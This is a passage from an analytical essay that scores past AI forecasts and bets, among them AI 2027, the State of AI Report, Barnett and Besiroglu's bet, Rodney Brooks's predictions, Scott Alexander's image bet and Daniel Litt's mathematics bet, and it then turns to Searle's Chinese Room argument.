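| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

One prediction has two scores because the team mistakenly published a graph that didn't match the forecasting model it meant to plot. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 0.66 times the pace on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the model. The prediction should be scored against the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

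In August 2026, the team raised its estimate to 70–90%. The new estimate isn't directly comparable to the earlier one because, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* discloses, the team had dropped the older predictions, including the SWE-bench one in the table. The scenario correctly predicted that coding would be the big story of early 2026 and was roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026, and its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

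*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a separate scorecard from April, classes 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only four are behind schedule, and the other 22 are either "emerging" or too early to test. Excluding those 22 raises the figure to 87%.

The scenario also described faster progress than some of the team expected. It places an AI that could outperform the best human programmers in 2027, but team member Eli Lifland's median forecast was 2030. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore slower than the scenario predicted but could still be consistent with Lifland's forecast.

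### Nine years of yearly predictions

Each autumn, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades the previous set. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reports 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded since 2018. The 2026 grades were the weakest in recent years, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

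That is a hit rate of 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 60%. It is weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast AI capabilities, because many of the predictions concern company takeovers, regulation or share prices. Of the 18 that the report labels "research", 10 were hits (56%), compared with 23 of the other 51 (45%). A gap that size could easily be due to chance. None of the predictions included a probability.

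The grading is strict in places and generous in others. In 2021, the report predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best score of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The result was 89.53%, which the report counted as a hit. It also predicted that a large AI company would acquire a company making chips for running AI models, and counted this as a hit after broadening "acquires" to "acquires or builds".

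### A bet against short timelines

Some of the clearest evidence comes from two people who bet against fast progress and conceded early. In April 2022, an online post claimed that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. Barnett later reviewed the milestones and was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been.

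| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | The trend already pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Wrong programs could pass the benchmark's tests |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had assumed |
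| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Spending on the existing trend would get there |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away | Still looked right |
| Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles is not very far |

The way the milestones combined also worked against Barnett and Besiroglu, who needed nearly all of them to fail. If each of the seven milestones had only a 23% chance and all were independent, the chance of two or more happening would be about 50%, so someone who thought each milestone was unlikely could still have lost money on average. The milestones were correlated, which helped the two somewhat by making it more likely that either several would happen or almost none would.

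Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December, both long before the deadline. When Barnett paid, AI had not clearly reached two of the milestones. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required at least 80% in each of the 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that it had met this requirement. His concession was therefore a forecast, and it proved correct, since by 2025 AI had passed the mathematics and other benchmark milestones, though not the dishes and driving milestones.

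Barnett lost the bet but did not adopt the view he had bet against. *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, gives 2047 as his median date for AI that transforms the economy, which it defines as world output growing by more than 30% in a year. He had underestimated how well language models could reason over many steps and how much companies would spend on training, but he still expected regulation and other delays to hold back the economic effects. The bet's milestones were meant to stand in for a claim about dangerous AI, but they measured something AI could do much earlier. Bets on benchmarks may not settle arguments about the economy for the same reason.

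### Predictions that came too early

Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded 12 predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated AI, and one, Taylor's own, underestimated it. Another was partly right, and one was correct (Marcus's prediction about his bet with Brundage).

Laboratory leaders made some of the failed predictions. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this false "in the relevant sense", because she doesn't think the number of lines is a useful measure. The result is open to argument because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, but AI was not doing 90% of programmers' work by September 2025. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds large models, made a failed prediction of AI smarter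 than any human. He also said in 2025 that "digital superintelligence" would arrive that year or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure".

Victor Taelin, who runs a small company, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The company did not achieve this, and Taelin has since said that AGI is more likely than not to arrive in 2026.

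At least one bold prediction from a laboratory appears to have come true. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, expected models to be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 supports his prediction, if succeeding half the time is good enough.

Taylor warns that her sample has a *selection effect*, because people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Predictions of moderate progress also get little attention. Suppose 200 people privately forecast a benchmark score that turns out to be 50%. Half expect 40% and half expect 60%, so their average forecast is exactly right. If nine in ten optimists but only one in ten cautious people post their forecasts, a reviewer will find 90 overestimates and 10 underestimates.

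Surveys and tournaments avoid much of this problem because the organisers choose the questions and record everyone's answers. The results still depend on who signs up, and AI Digest recruited mainly through its own followers.

The reviews also cover different kinds of prediction. Taylor's list includes a prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months, and the AI Digest survey had no comparable question. Only a few of Taylor's 12 predictions are about model performance in a form that a survey might have used. One of these was that AI would score 75% on a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score she found was 37.2%.

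### What forecasters tend to get wrong

Forecasters have done worst on **mathematics**, where AI has usually exceeded their expectations. They also expected AI to take longer to master FrontierMath than it did. After the first batch of First Proof, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that AI had done better than he expected. Besiroglu has changed his position on AI in mathematics. In 2025, he bet Litt that within five years AI could write number theory papers good enough for a top journal, for at most $100,000 each. One forecaster did overestimate AI in mathematics, giving a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came almost a year after his deadline and used a different company's model.

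Forecasts of other **benchmarks** were too low in 2021 and 2022 but fairly accurate for 2025. Longer trends probably helped.

**Revenue** forecasts have missed in both directions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* (2026) calls this his clearest miss because the highest estimate for March 2026 was $60 billion. But the deadline was still three months away, and at 2025's growth rate, revenue would reach about $89 billion by then, roughly $11 billion short of his forecast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) also finds that revenue is behind his forecast, and cites much lower figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic.

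People have more often overestimated AI on messy tasks, where the goal is vague and mistakes are hard to detect. The State of AI Report predicted that by 2026 a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases completed by AI agents, and later found no evidence that any had. "AI 2027" more accurately predicted that the agents of 2025 would be unreliable and struggle to find widespread use.

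There is very little evidence about how accurate forecasts about **physical robots** have been. Most of the surveys included no questions about robots. The dishwashing milestone was the only one Barnett still defended, and a robot that puts away dishes was also one of the feats Yudkowsky's panellists named in 2017.

Forecasts of economic effects mostly have later deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 2%, and to use 7% of the country's electricity, up from 1%. It is too early to grade either forecast. The institute has already corrected its account of one question, which asked people to predict how others would later judge AI progress, because their answers were not probabilities for the progress itself.

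### Patel changes his mind and Erdil keeps a longer estimate

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, used to make a similar distinction between benchmarks and messy work. Epoch AI quotes his remark that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. In 2025, he gave 2028 as his median date for AI that could do his small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices.

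Patel shortened his AI timeline in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

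Patel published both his old estimate and his new one, with the evidence that came between them, which is useful. It is less clear whether that evidence justifies so large a change. Forecasters have underestimated AI most in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and tax returns and research plans are harder to check. Patel's revision makes sense if the methods that worked in mathematics will also work where feedback is slow and ambiguous, but the forecasting record doesn't show that they will. His tax prediction would be a good test, because doing taxes is the kind of messy task on which he used to think AI was slow.

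Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects automation to take longer. In 2025, he gave about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

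Erdil can accept that benchmark scores will rise quickly and still think that they are weak evidence of how soon AI will replace workers. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore can't show whether Erdil or Lifland is right.

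### Few questions, and most of them linked

The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents but only five benchmark questions, and those were linked. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the questions are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two. Even a hundred such questions would be worth about two, because one unexpected advance, such as reasoning models, moves all of them at once.

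There is strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI performance on mathematics and language benchmarks in the early 2020s, but only weak evidence that any group of forecasters has a lasting advantage. A forecaster who expected fast progress in 2022 may have understood language models or may expect fast progress in everything, and these two kinds of forecaster would look the same until progress slowed.

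Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't helped identify whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

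## What happened when critics named something AI could not do?

Some critics have named specific tasks that they said AI could not do, or would not do by a given date. AI has since done several of them, and those critics then had to decide whether they had been wrong about AI or had only chosen a poor test.

### Chess and pronouns

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and one of the first prominent critics of AI, wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, and AI researchers treated the defeat as a refutation. Dreyfus replied that he was only describing the programs of 1965. The reply is fair, since he wrote in the present tense, but it means he had made no claim about later programs.

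In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus believed that strong human players see at once which few moves matter. Deep Blue's win showed that computers can play superb chess, but it didn't test his theory of human skill because the machine relied on brute-force search.

The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque made a clearer claim about what success would mean when he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. A machine is given a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque thought that a large collection of English text might not help a machine much, and that a machine that answered correctly would very probably be thinking.

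By 2019, language models, which learn from such collections, were getting about 90% of the questions right. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge, reviewed the result with Gary Marcus and others in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They concluded that the models had passed without acquiring human common sense. So Levesque was wrong about what models could learn to do from text, and the challenge's proponents now accept that success on it means much less than he expected.

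### Rodney Brooks's predictions since 2018

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He labelled each prediction "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which meant not before 2050.

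Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judges that the predictions have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall, though he thinks many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic.

In mid-2026, Brooks judged seven of his predictions before their deadlines in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and dropped the long tables from his yearly reviews. Nineteen predictions remain open, including five marked "not in my lifetime".

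| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Why Brooks decided it early |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027 | No city has given it any thought, except perhaps Singapore |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Their share was under 8.5% in 2025 |
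| A robot physically helps elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No robot reliably does even one of them |
| Robots in use carry packages from a vehicle into a house | No earlier than 2028 | Nobody has given a plausible demonstration |
| Paying customers regularly fly into orbit | No earlier than 2027 | The main organiser of such flights has none in 2026 |
| Suborbital tourist flights leave more than once a week | By 2026 | A miss, because both companies in the business have paused their flights |

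Deciding early is reasonable in most of these cases. Electric cars, for example, would have had to more than triple their share of US sales within months. Brooks's robot predictions are the most relevant to AI, and they have been right, unlike those of many companies. He says today's humanoid robots perform in "homes" that are really film sets, with wide walkways and no people or clutter.

But six of the seven predictions were that something would *not* happen yet. The only prediction that something would happen by a deadline failed. The tables Brooks reprinted contain 36 "no earlier than" dates and ten "by" dates, so his record mainly shows that he is good at resisting hype.

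A "no earlier than" prediction is hard to score. "No earlier than 2028" is right if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" for every event would almost never be wrong. These predictions also don't include probabilities. Two people could both have predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would reach 50 cities "no earlier than 2028", even if one was 60% sure and the other 99% sure. If they are right, their Brier scores would be 0.16 and 0.0001.

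A prediction with both an earliest and a latest date is more informative than one with a single date. Brooks predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 but by 2031. He would be wrong if a ban came before 2027 or if none came by 2031, and he now says the later date is in "grave danger".

Brooks's best-known prediction about AI software was that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) He counts language models as that next big thing, but says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what it would be. Language models are a product of deep learning, though, so a strict judge would say that nothing beyond it has yet taken over.

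### Waymo's remote helpers

In January 2025, Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers cases where something he expected to take much longer appears to have happened, but the technology isn't what companies had promised. His main example is Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service.

Brooks describes three groups of people who help Waymo's cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers get about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

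The role of Waymo's remote staff became apparent on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests at once that replies came late and stationary cars blocked junctions.

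Brooks's category is justified because companies sometimes make a prediction come true by changing what its words mean. In 2018, a "flying car" meant a car that could drive on roads and also fly, but companies now use the term for electric helicopters without wheels. If Brooks accepted every new definition, his scores would depend on how companies market their products.

The problem is that Brooks himself decides what counts as "driverless". He says he meant *really* driverless, but most of his predictions don't mention remote help. For the prediction about 50 cities, he has now relaxed the rule and will count services like Waymo's, though not cars with a safety driver in a front seat. This is generous, because it makes the prediction easier to prove wrong.

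Another prediction shows why Brooks should apply the same rule throughout. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. He himself writes that today's self-driving taxis feel like Uber or Lyft without the driver. Allowing remote help hardly affects his prediction about 50 cities, which Waymo won't reach in time anyway, but it would make this one look wrong by several years. Waymo has not refuted this prediction if remote help is ruled out.

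Brooks's newer predictions, which cover 2026 to 2035, are vaguer than his old ones. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and that language models which can explain what data led to their answers will be key to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. He calls these predictions directional and promises to review them every year, but none has a number that could settle it. For self-driving cars he does name a measure, how often humans intervene, and he complains that companies don't disclose the humans involved.

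### Scott Alexander's bet on pictures

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to follow complicated picture descriptions within three years. OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, usually drew all the right things but combined them wrongly. For example, if someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability *compositionality*, which means combining parts correctly into a whole. Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general AI.

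*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions. Alexander would win if, for at least three descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. The pictures could show robots instead of people, because some models at the time refused to draw people.

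| Date | Model | Descriptions drawn correctly | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5, later 1 of 5 | Alexander, then the data company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's approval |

Alexander claimed victory after three months, but his readers objected that the pictures weren't quite right, and Surge's professional graders agreed. They rejected one picture because the basketball was more orange than red and the robot didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited. Optimists can also be tempted to change a standard, and in this case an outside grader prevented it.

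The terms favored Alexander. A model that gets one picture in ten right has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one good picture in ten, and about a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of the five descriptions. Vitor, who lost the bet, agreed that choosing the best of ten made the task too easy in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, apparently during the argument over the 2022 pictures. He had noticed this soon after making the bet but would not pull out. It made no difference in the end, since ChatGPT 4o, by Alexander's account, got all five right on the first try.

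Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but rejected Alexander's suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked the same model to draw five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times.

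His own tests suggest that memorised prompts weren't the main explanation, though. Given a new prompt about as complicated as the ones in the bet, the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. One picture is very little evidence, but it fits the idea that the model had a real ability that failed when the description became too long or too strange. Alexander had found the same thing when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, and the model couldn't get everything right.

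Vitor was wrong to be pessimistic about these five descriptions, but Marcus was right that models still made compositional mistakes. Alexander thinks that deeper pattern-matching eventually becomes what people call understanding, but five pictures can't show whether he is right.

### Gary Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus ended his reply with a new prediction that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. He had needed less than an hour to find half a dozen. The prediction would be simple to test if "easy" were defined by that same standard. For example, he could agree to concede if, by then, a neutral tester can't find six failures that a teenager would notice within an hour of searching.

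Marcus also makes predictions for each year. He counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. That is 94%, about what we should expect if "high confidence" means 90% or more. He correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, although Musk and others had said it would.

But Marcus graded himself, and several of the results he mentions are judgements, such as that GPT-5 was underwhelming and AI agents were unreliable. Someone who found agents useful could grade the same predictions quite differently. Many of the predictions were also that little would change in twelve months, which is often likely to be right. The 16 hits are good evidence that Marcus saw through some of the hype of 2025. They are much weaker evidence for his view that language models face inherent limits, because someone who merely expected slower progress could have made many of the same predictions.

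His predictions for 2026 have had mixed results so far:

- **No AGI in 2026 or 2027.** This looks safe for 2026, since even Patel's shortened timeline runs to 2030.
- **Humanoid robots for the home will be "all demo and very little product".** This also looks right, and Brooks was saying the same in the middle of the year.
- **Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate.** (World models are internal simulations of how things behave, and neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules.) Marcus doesn't say how to measure the amount of work, so this would be very hard to get wrong.
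- **People will remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble.** The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq share index stood about 12% below its October record in early November 2026. Prices did fall, then, but from a peak in 2026. Marcus had added that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes it difficult to say what could have refuted him.
- **The backlash against AI will grow, and AI will be an issue in the US midterm elections.** Reuters reported in November that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres, which suggests that AI had become political. Marcus also wrote that President Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, and nothing that happens in 2026 could contradict that.

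Marcus added that he expected to do worse in 2026 than in 2025 because the field had become more open to new ideas. None of his 2026 predictions is about a task that a language model would fail, although he is best known for pointing out such limits. He also didn't predict whether AI would solve famous problems in mathematics, which turned out to be the year's biggest surprise.

In the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Marcus asked which of his claims had been wrong. He said his main claim in 2022 had been that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or reasoning. A reader answered with examples that Marcus had used against GPT-2, an early language model, and that models now handle well. But Marcus had offered those examples as illustrations and never said he would give up the general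 claim if models solved them. The claim about scaling is also hard to test now, because companies have both added data and changed their training methods.

### Daniel Litt's bet on mathematics papers

Daniel Litt gave a much clearer threshold in March 2025, when he bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write top-level number theory papers on its own by 2030. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250. Litt would break even on average with a 75% chance of winning, so he presumably thought his chance was higher.

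The standard was the level of papers published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals. According to Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, the limit of $100,000 per paper applied to computing, and the AI could not receive detailed mathematical guidance. Litt himself would judge the result.

Litt was both a bettor and the judge, which is a conflict of interest, but he dealt with it well. In the discussion under Besiroglu's question, he said that the AI would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, though a single result as important as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough. He also foresaw that models might write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. If the outcome was unclear, he intended to lean towards giving Besiroglu the win.

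In February 2026, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose and that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. His statement appears in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. He saw nothing mystical about mathematical research that would prevent models from doing it, but he wasn't yet sure that they could produce new techniques, interesting definitions or the right questions.

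Litt conceded in early August, less than 18 months into a bet that was supposed to last almost five years. OpenAI had just announced ten significant results from its Astra model. Like Barnett in 2023, Litt conceded based on a forecast. He told Be Giant that AI still hadn't met the terms but that he expected it to very soon.

Litt also explained his mistake. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models were producing excellent work in a small part of mathematics. In 2025 he had noticed that they knew far more than any mathematician yet weren't doing good research, and had concluded that they lacked some necessary skills. Some of those skills were easier to acquire than he expected, and the models were strong enough elsewhere to do without the others. Critics who name a task AI can't do often reason from how humans do it, so they can easily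 make the same mistake.

Results since August support Litt's decision. By September, Litt (2026) was writing in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were autonomously resolving major open questions. OpenAI's October release included a major advance in number theory, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Leech and colleagues report that the proof is 199 pages long and has a complete formal version in Lean.

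They estimate that a typical result in the release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, far below the limit in the bet. The zeta result probably cost much more, because OpenAI did not find it by its usual procedure. Litt had already conceded by the time of the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. That proof would not have met his exception, because Alpöge guided the models.

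### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

After OpenAI's August announcement, some people suggested that in mathematics, AI was particularly good at finding counterexamples, which are single cases that prove a general statement false. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, noted that AI could also prove difficult theorems, but that almost all of the most famous problems it had solved by then were settled by counterexamples.

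The idea is harder to test than it sounds, because mathematicians can reword many theorems as counterexamples. Gowers gives the example of Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Its negation is that, for every number N, some odd number larger than N is not such a sum. Vinogradov refuted this by finding an N for which it fails, so he technically found a counterexample. But nearly all of his work went into proving something about every large odd number, and no mathematician would call the result a counterexample. The classification depends on where the difficulty lay, and experts can disagree about that.

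Damon Binder tested the idea on many more problems in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which also appeared on LessWrong under the name djbinder. Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematics papers mentioned them, then checked which ones people and AI had solved.

| Share of solved problems in the top 300 | AI, since May 2026 | People, over the last decade |
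|---|---|---|
| Explicit counterexamples | about a fifth | about a quarter |
| All disproofs, including explicit counterexamples | about a third | about a third |

The claim that AI *mainly* finds counterexamples is false by this count. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. The two counts overlap because the release included many well-known problems, but the second also covers hundreds of less famous ones.

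Binder's figures don't show that AI is worse than people at finding counterexamples. His tables list 95 of the top 300 problems as solved since May and 177 as solved between 1975 and 2025. With samples that small, chance could easily produce the difference between a fifth and a quarter.

The weaker claim that AI is *especially good* at finding counterexamples could also still be true. Testing it would require comparing how often AI succeeds on false conjectures and on true ones. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and nobody knows how many of the unsolved ones are false. If only a tenth of all 4,000 were false, a 21% share of counterexamples among the model's solutions would suggest that it is better at disproving conjectures than at proving them.

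Gowers had treated the idea as a possibility to examine, and he wrote that his post would soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August 2026. Binder's count appeared less than four months later. Anyone who still believes AI is better at one kind of mathematics now needs a different dividing line, and should say how the problems will be sorted before counting them.

### When is it fair to raise the bar?

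Alexander argued that whenever people had said AI could never do something without real understanding, AI had done it through better pattern-matching. He gave the last part of his post a mock epitaph for his opponents' goalposts. People who accuse critics of moving the goalposts suspect them of inventing a harder test each time AI passes the last one, so that nothing can prove them wrong.

Sometimes a harder test is justified because the old one turned out to be a poor proxy for the ability it was supposed to measure, as the Winograd schemas did. ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice.

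A critic can call any test a poor proxy once AI has passed it, so it helps to check when the critic first objected. If the critic made the objection, or named the harder test, before AI passed the easier one, then AI's success can't have prompted it.

| AI's success | Later objection | Did anyone make it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Models solve Winograd schemas, 2019 | They did it without common sense | Levesque had expected a correct machine to be thinking |
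| Waymo carries passengers with no driver in the car | Remote staff help the cars | Brooks says he meant this in 2018, but most of his predictions don't mention it |
| ChatGPT 4o draws Alexander's five pictures, 2025 | A few prompts don't show a general ability | Yes, Marcus did in June 2022 |
| Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Alpöge guided the models | Yes, Marcus's 2024 bet with Brundage limits human involvement |

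Marcus does well on this check, because in 2022 he told Alexander that the real question was whether the general phenomenon would persist, whatever happened to particular prompts. Edwin Chen, who ran Surge, which had graded the pictures, also doubted the test and had no obvious reason to protect either side. In January 2024, when DALL-E 3 was one description short of winning the bet, he wrote in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that he expected AI to win by 2025, but he asked how well the bet measured image understanding.

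An objection made in advance isn't always a good one. A critic could list fifty further tests and always have one left that AI hadn't passed. Marcus's general point about prompts could be made about any finite set of examples, so by itself it would excuse every failure of his predictions. It becomes a serious claim only when paired with a prediction like his for the end of 2027.

Critics who object to a test after a machine passes it aren't always making excuses. Some flaws in a test become visible only when a machine exploits them, and modern language models did not exist when Levesque designed the Winograd Schema Challenge. But these critics need new evidence, such as fresh questions of the same difficulty that the machine gets wrong. Much harder questions aren't enough, which is the weakness of Marcus's five-legged dog example.

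Critics can also use a task as a one-way test. Anyone with ordinary common sense can solve Winograd schemas, so a machine that fails them probably lacks common sense, but a machine that passes them might lack it too. This reasoning is logical, but it means no score on the test could prove the critic wrong. Critics who intend a test to work this way should say so while machines are still failing it.

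The same check applies to people who see a success as a sign of something larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that this proof differs from earlier ones because people had named the problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Before then, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Yudkowsky gives no count for his claim that people named this problem more often than any other. But at least one sceptic, Litt, had named it as an exception in 2025 and had also specified that the AI would have to work alone.

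## Can a system's behaviour refute the claim that it does not understand?

Some people who deny that AI understands anything do not expect it to fail at any particular task. The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for this view in 1980, when some AI researchers claimed that their programs literally understood English sentences.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the instructions he passes out symbols that answer them correctly. The people outside conclude that the room contains a Chinese speaker, but Searle still doesn't understand any Chinese. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his conclusion that no computer could understand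 Chinese just by running the right program, because it would have nothing that the man in the room lacks.

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that the room's answers are correct, so no test score could count against him. A language model that passed every Chinese exam would be in the same position as the room. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful for simulating mental abilities.

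Searle therefore does not belong among the critics whose predictions failed. He holds a philosophical thesis, that programs manipulate symbols by their shape and that this can never be enough for meaning. The thesis may be wrong, but refuting it would require a philosophical argument rather than a benchmark result.

A common objection is that Searle is only part of the room. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without ever having heard of chess. That person might not know how to play, but perhaps the person, the instructions and the paper together do. The philosopher David Cole similarly argues that none of a person's neurons understands English, but the person does. These examples show that Searle needs a further premise to get from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", though they don't prove that the room understands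 Chinese.

Searle's assumption also means that the Chinese Room argument gives no reason to expect AI to fail at any task. Someone who cites the argument and then predicts that AI will never translate a novel well needs a separate argument for that prediction.

### The octopus test

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, start from a similar idea but reach a conclusion that a test could refute. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define *form* as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. *Meaning* is the relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They write it as

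M ⊆ E × I,

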